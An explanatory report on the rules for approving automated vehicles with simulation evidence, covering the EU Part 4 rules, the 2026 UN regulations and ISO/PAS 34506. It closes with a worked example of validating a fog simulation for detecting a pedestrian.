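Part 4 sets no numerical limit on the simulation-to-reality gap. The maker chooses the tolerance and must justify it for the purpose of the test. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a non-binding guide from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls it "practically impossible" to set meaningful thresholds for every combination because virtual tests vary too much.

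They also consider validation insufficient on its own, because it covers a limited range of conditions and real data are hard to obtain. Their guide offers several ways to grade a toolchain and its use. One scale describes how much a simulation can contribute to approval:

| Use of the simulation | Contribution to approval |
|---|---|
| Development and familiarisation | None |
| Analysis of critical points | Explores the system's behaviour and covers selected critical tests |
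| Partial credit | Counts for part of the test range, with additional physical tests |
| Full credit | Replaces physical tests |

Another scale, adapted from NASA, grades validation from 0 to 4. At level 2, most of the important outputs agree with data from a sufficiently similar system or situation. Level 4 requires all outputs to agree with the real system over its full range of operation in its real environment. A comparison with chamber fog could reach level 2, or perhaps level 3 if the authority accepts the chamber as representative. Level 4 would require natural fog.

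The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of a safety target for the vehicle itself, and it lets makers use other measures. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this target. A hundred vehicles driving day and night would need about 34 years to do that, so makers have a strong incentive to seek credit for simulation.

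In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking. Until then, makers of driverless vehicles had relied on a scheme that limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year. The Commission wants to lift this limit for valet parking first. A car that parks itself may drive at no more than 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

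The amendment left Part 4 unchanged, and it concerns a use in which fog matters relatively little. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can stop in about 9 metres, and in fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian 9 metres away keeps 58 per cent of their contrast.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a separate treaty, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

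The global rules for driverless vehicles require makers to run an audited safety management system, to test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to monitor them after sale. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the test environments must meet strict credibility criteria, and the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

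These criteria also apply to physical tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says the draft requires makers to show that their track and road tests are credible too. A maker who tests under sprinklers could therefore submit measurements such as Xia and colleagues' equivalent rainfall to show what natural rain the test represents.

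The maker combines all this evidence in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, contrasts this approach with setting a single performance threshold. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring. The approach suits very different kinds of vehicle, but it makes approval depend more on how well the authority can find weaknesses in the maker's argument.

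According to the summary in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment to GTR 26 proposed two weeks before the vote would require makers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A fog program, for example, might simulate only uniform fog, in daylight, above a minimum visibility.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the formal notice on 30 July, which gave the countries in the agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. A country can also accept the regulation but delay applying it. UN News had reported in June that the rules would probably take effect in about a month.

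GTR 26 has a different status, because a vote by the forum does not by itself oblige an American manufacturer to validate its fog simulations. After the forum votes for such a regulation, each member of the treaty is expected to begin incorporating all or part of it into national law, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A member that decides it cannot do so must give the forum its reasons in writing.

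The forum is also preparing guidance on both sets of rules. A May draft from UNECE covers how to assess the credibility of simulations, but it creates no new obligations. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Some countries wanted it sooner, while others feared that changing the schedule would disrupt their national consultations.

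The United Nations rules for driver-assistance systems also have an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. These rules apply to systems that a driver must supervise at all times, as Tesla requires for FSD.

### ISO/PAS 34506

An authority that receives simulation handbooks from several makers needs a consistent way to judge them. ISO published one, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, in November 2026, as Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports. The specification describes how to qualify a virtual test environment. A "publicly available specification" (PAS) is a document that ISO can publish before it has the wider agreement needed for a full standard.

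The document covers the simulation's performance, how its makers developed it, and how engineers use it. Problems in any of these areas can affect a fog test. The simulated fog may shorten detection distances too little, a developer may change the lidar model without repeating the validation, or an engineer may enter a visibility based on the older 2 per cent convention.

Manufacturers can use a qualification under ISO/PAS 34506 to support an application under Regulation 185, but they still have to meet the regulation's own requirements. Neither Highways News nor the UN summaries of Regulation 185 and GTR 26 mention a numerical limit on the simulation-to-reality gap.

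Daniel Quirke, who leads global policy on automated vehicles at the developer Wayve, told Highways News that simulation is "at the core of any credible safety case". He welcomed a single standard but hoped it would expand to cover the latest simulation methods. He may have meant neural networks that generate scenes, like Waymo's. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, who co-led the project, expects the document to make safety validation more efficient.

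### Support and unresolved problems

Vehicle makers and governments have mostly welcomed the UN rules. The international makers' association, OICA, said the industry was pleased that the rules connect countries with different certification systems. AAMVA (2026), which represents vehicle administrators in North America, supported the draft's focus on performance instead of prescriptive requirements. China's representative said the country's regulation builds on the draft but adds more detailed provisions.

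Since June, several governments have identified problems in the text of Regulation 185, according to summaries of their papers on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. In September, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. If such a mismatch affected virtual tests, a manufacturer and an authority could disagree about what the manufacturer has to prove.

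An October paper from the European Commission listed testing and credibility issues that the original texts had not addressed or that need further work. These issues include how to generate evidence and how to test whether a safety case is suitable. A new UN workshop on applying the rules first met on 15 October.

In an end-to-end system, one AI model performs the entire driving task, from perception to decisions. Japan warned in a paper that engineers have little insight into how such a model decides and may struggle to reproduce its behaviour. The model may also produce no list of objects. In that case, its maker could not report how often it detects pedestrians in fog and would have to compare the vehicle's braking in real and simulated tests instead.

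In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. It is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

### A pedestrian in fog with 50 metres' visibility

The EU text is detailed enough to apply to an invented example. A maker wants approval for a vehicle that drives at 50 kilometres an hour in daytime fog with visibility of 50 metres. The maker claims that the perception system detects pedestrians early enough for the vehicle to stop. The vehicle needs 20.7 metres to stop, with the braking assumed earlier. In the simulation, it detects an adult pedestrian 24 metres away and stops with 3.3 metres to spare.

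The table shows what the maker would have to document and some reasons for an assessor to reject the evidence.

| Subject | What the maker documents | Possible reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and toolchain | The claim, and the versions of the fog program, sensor models and vehicle software | The simulator sends the vehicle a finished list of objects, so the test bypasses perception |
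| Assumptions and limits | Uniform daytime fog with a visibility of 50 to 200 metres | The maker also uses the results to support night driving |
| Real data | Track or chamber recordings, with the measured visibility and its error | The maker used the same recordings to adjust the fog program and to validate it |
| Sensitivity | The effects of visibility, droplet size and clothing on detection distance | The maker varied only the visibility |
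| Validation | Real and simulated detection distances, and a justified tolerance | The maker compared only the appearance of the images |
| Uncertainty | The likely range of results and a safety margin | The margin ignores errors in the measured visibility |

In the Joint Research Centre's guide, Ciuffo and colleagues recommend validating a model in different scenarios from those used to calibrate it. Part 4 does not explicitly require this, so an assessor who objects to the reuse of recordings would have to rely partly on the guide.

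The tolerance is likely to be the hardest part to agree on. Suppose the real vehicle detects the pedestrian at an average of 20 metres on the track, compared with 24 in the simulation, so the simulated distance is 20 per cent too long. S2R-Bench accepts errors of up to 30 per cent, and a maker who adopted that tolerance would call the simulation valid. But the vehicle needs 20.7 metres to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian if it detected them at the average real distance.

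An assessor could reject the 30 per cent tolerance because it does not suit the purpose of the test. The simulated vehicle stops only 3.3 metres before the pedestrian, so an error larger than that can change the verdict. If the simulated vehicle had detected the pedestrian at 40 metres, an error of 4 metres would not have changed the verdict.

A statistical test can also make a poor simulation look acceptable. Among the methods that Ciuffo and colleagues describe is the t-test, which starts from the assumption that the model is accurate and checks whether the data contradict it. For N track runs with an average of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, and a simulated value of μ₀, it uses

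t = (x̄ − μ₀)√N/s

Suppose the real detection distances have a standard deviation of 5 metres. With four track runs, t is (20 − 24) × 2/5, or −1.6. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the simulation fails only if t is below −3.2 or above 3.2, so it passes. With 16 runs and the same average, t is −3.2 and the limits are about ±2.1, so the simulation fails. A maker could therefore pass this check by doing fewer track tests. To prevent this, the assessor could require the maker to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error is smaller than the tolerance.

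Matching averages would not show that the simulation is accurate either. If the real vehicle also detected the pedestrian at an average of 24 metres, but with the same spread of 5 metres, it would detect them too late in about a quarter of the runs. A simulation that gives 24 metres every time would pass every run. The maker should therefore compare how often the real and simulated vehicles stop in time, as well as their average detection distances. Part 4 allows this measure but does not require it.

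The maker then has to account for errors in the fog measurements. In the CARISSMA hall, a nominal visibility of 20 metres varied by 15 per cent in either direction. A similar variation around 50 metres would give visibilities of 42.5 to 57.5 metres. If the camera needs a fixed contrast to detect the pedestrian, the detection distance is proportional to the visibility, so the 24-metre detection distance could fall anywhere from 20.4 to 27.6 metres. At 20.4 metres, the vehicle would detect the pedestrian slightly too late.

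A lower speed is one possible safety margin. At 40 kilometres an hour, the vehicle needs only about 14.4 metres to stop. The regulation recognises reduced speed in bad weather as a way to keep a vehicle safe, but the maker would need to show that the vehicle reliably detects the fog and slows down.

The assessor also has to decide how far beyond the real test conditions the maker can use the simulation. If the maker validated it at visibilities of 60 to 100 metres, using it at 50 metres is extrapolation. Ciuffo and colleagues ask makers to state how much they extrapolate and whether the physics in the model still applies. For an ordinary camera in uniform daytime fog, the same formula holds at 50 metres as at 60. The formula does not hold at night, so the same validation results could not support a claim about night driving.

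Part 4 goes further by requiring makers to choose validation scenarios that are sufficient for the toolchain to perform "in the same manner" in other scenarios. No finite set of tests can guarantee that, and Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that validation cannot ensure accuracy over an unlimited range.

The regulation does not specify how many paired fog tests are enough, which clothes the pedestrians should wear, or whether chamber fog can stand in for natural fog, so these remain matters of judgement. ISO 34505 can help the maker choose scenarios, but two competent authorities could still reach different conclusions from the same handbook. An authority with doubts could still accept some of the simulated evidence. It could limit the envelope to the conditions in which the maker has enough real data, or give partial credit and ask for more track tests at a visibility of 50 metres.

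After approval, the EU rules require the maker to report safety-critical events without delay. If the vehicle drove outside its operational design domain and the problem needs a remedy, the maker must report it within a month. Every year, the maker must also show that the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before their release. These reports could reveal that the simulated fog was too easy, although they may leave out near misses that the vehicle never detected.
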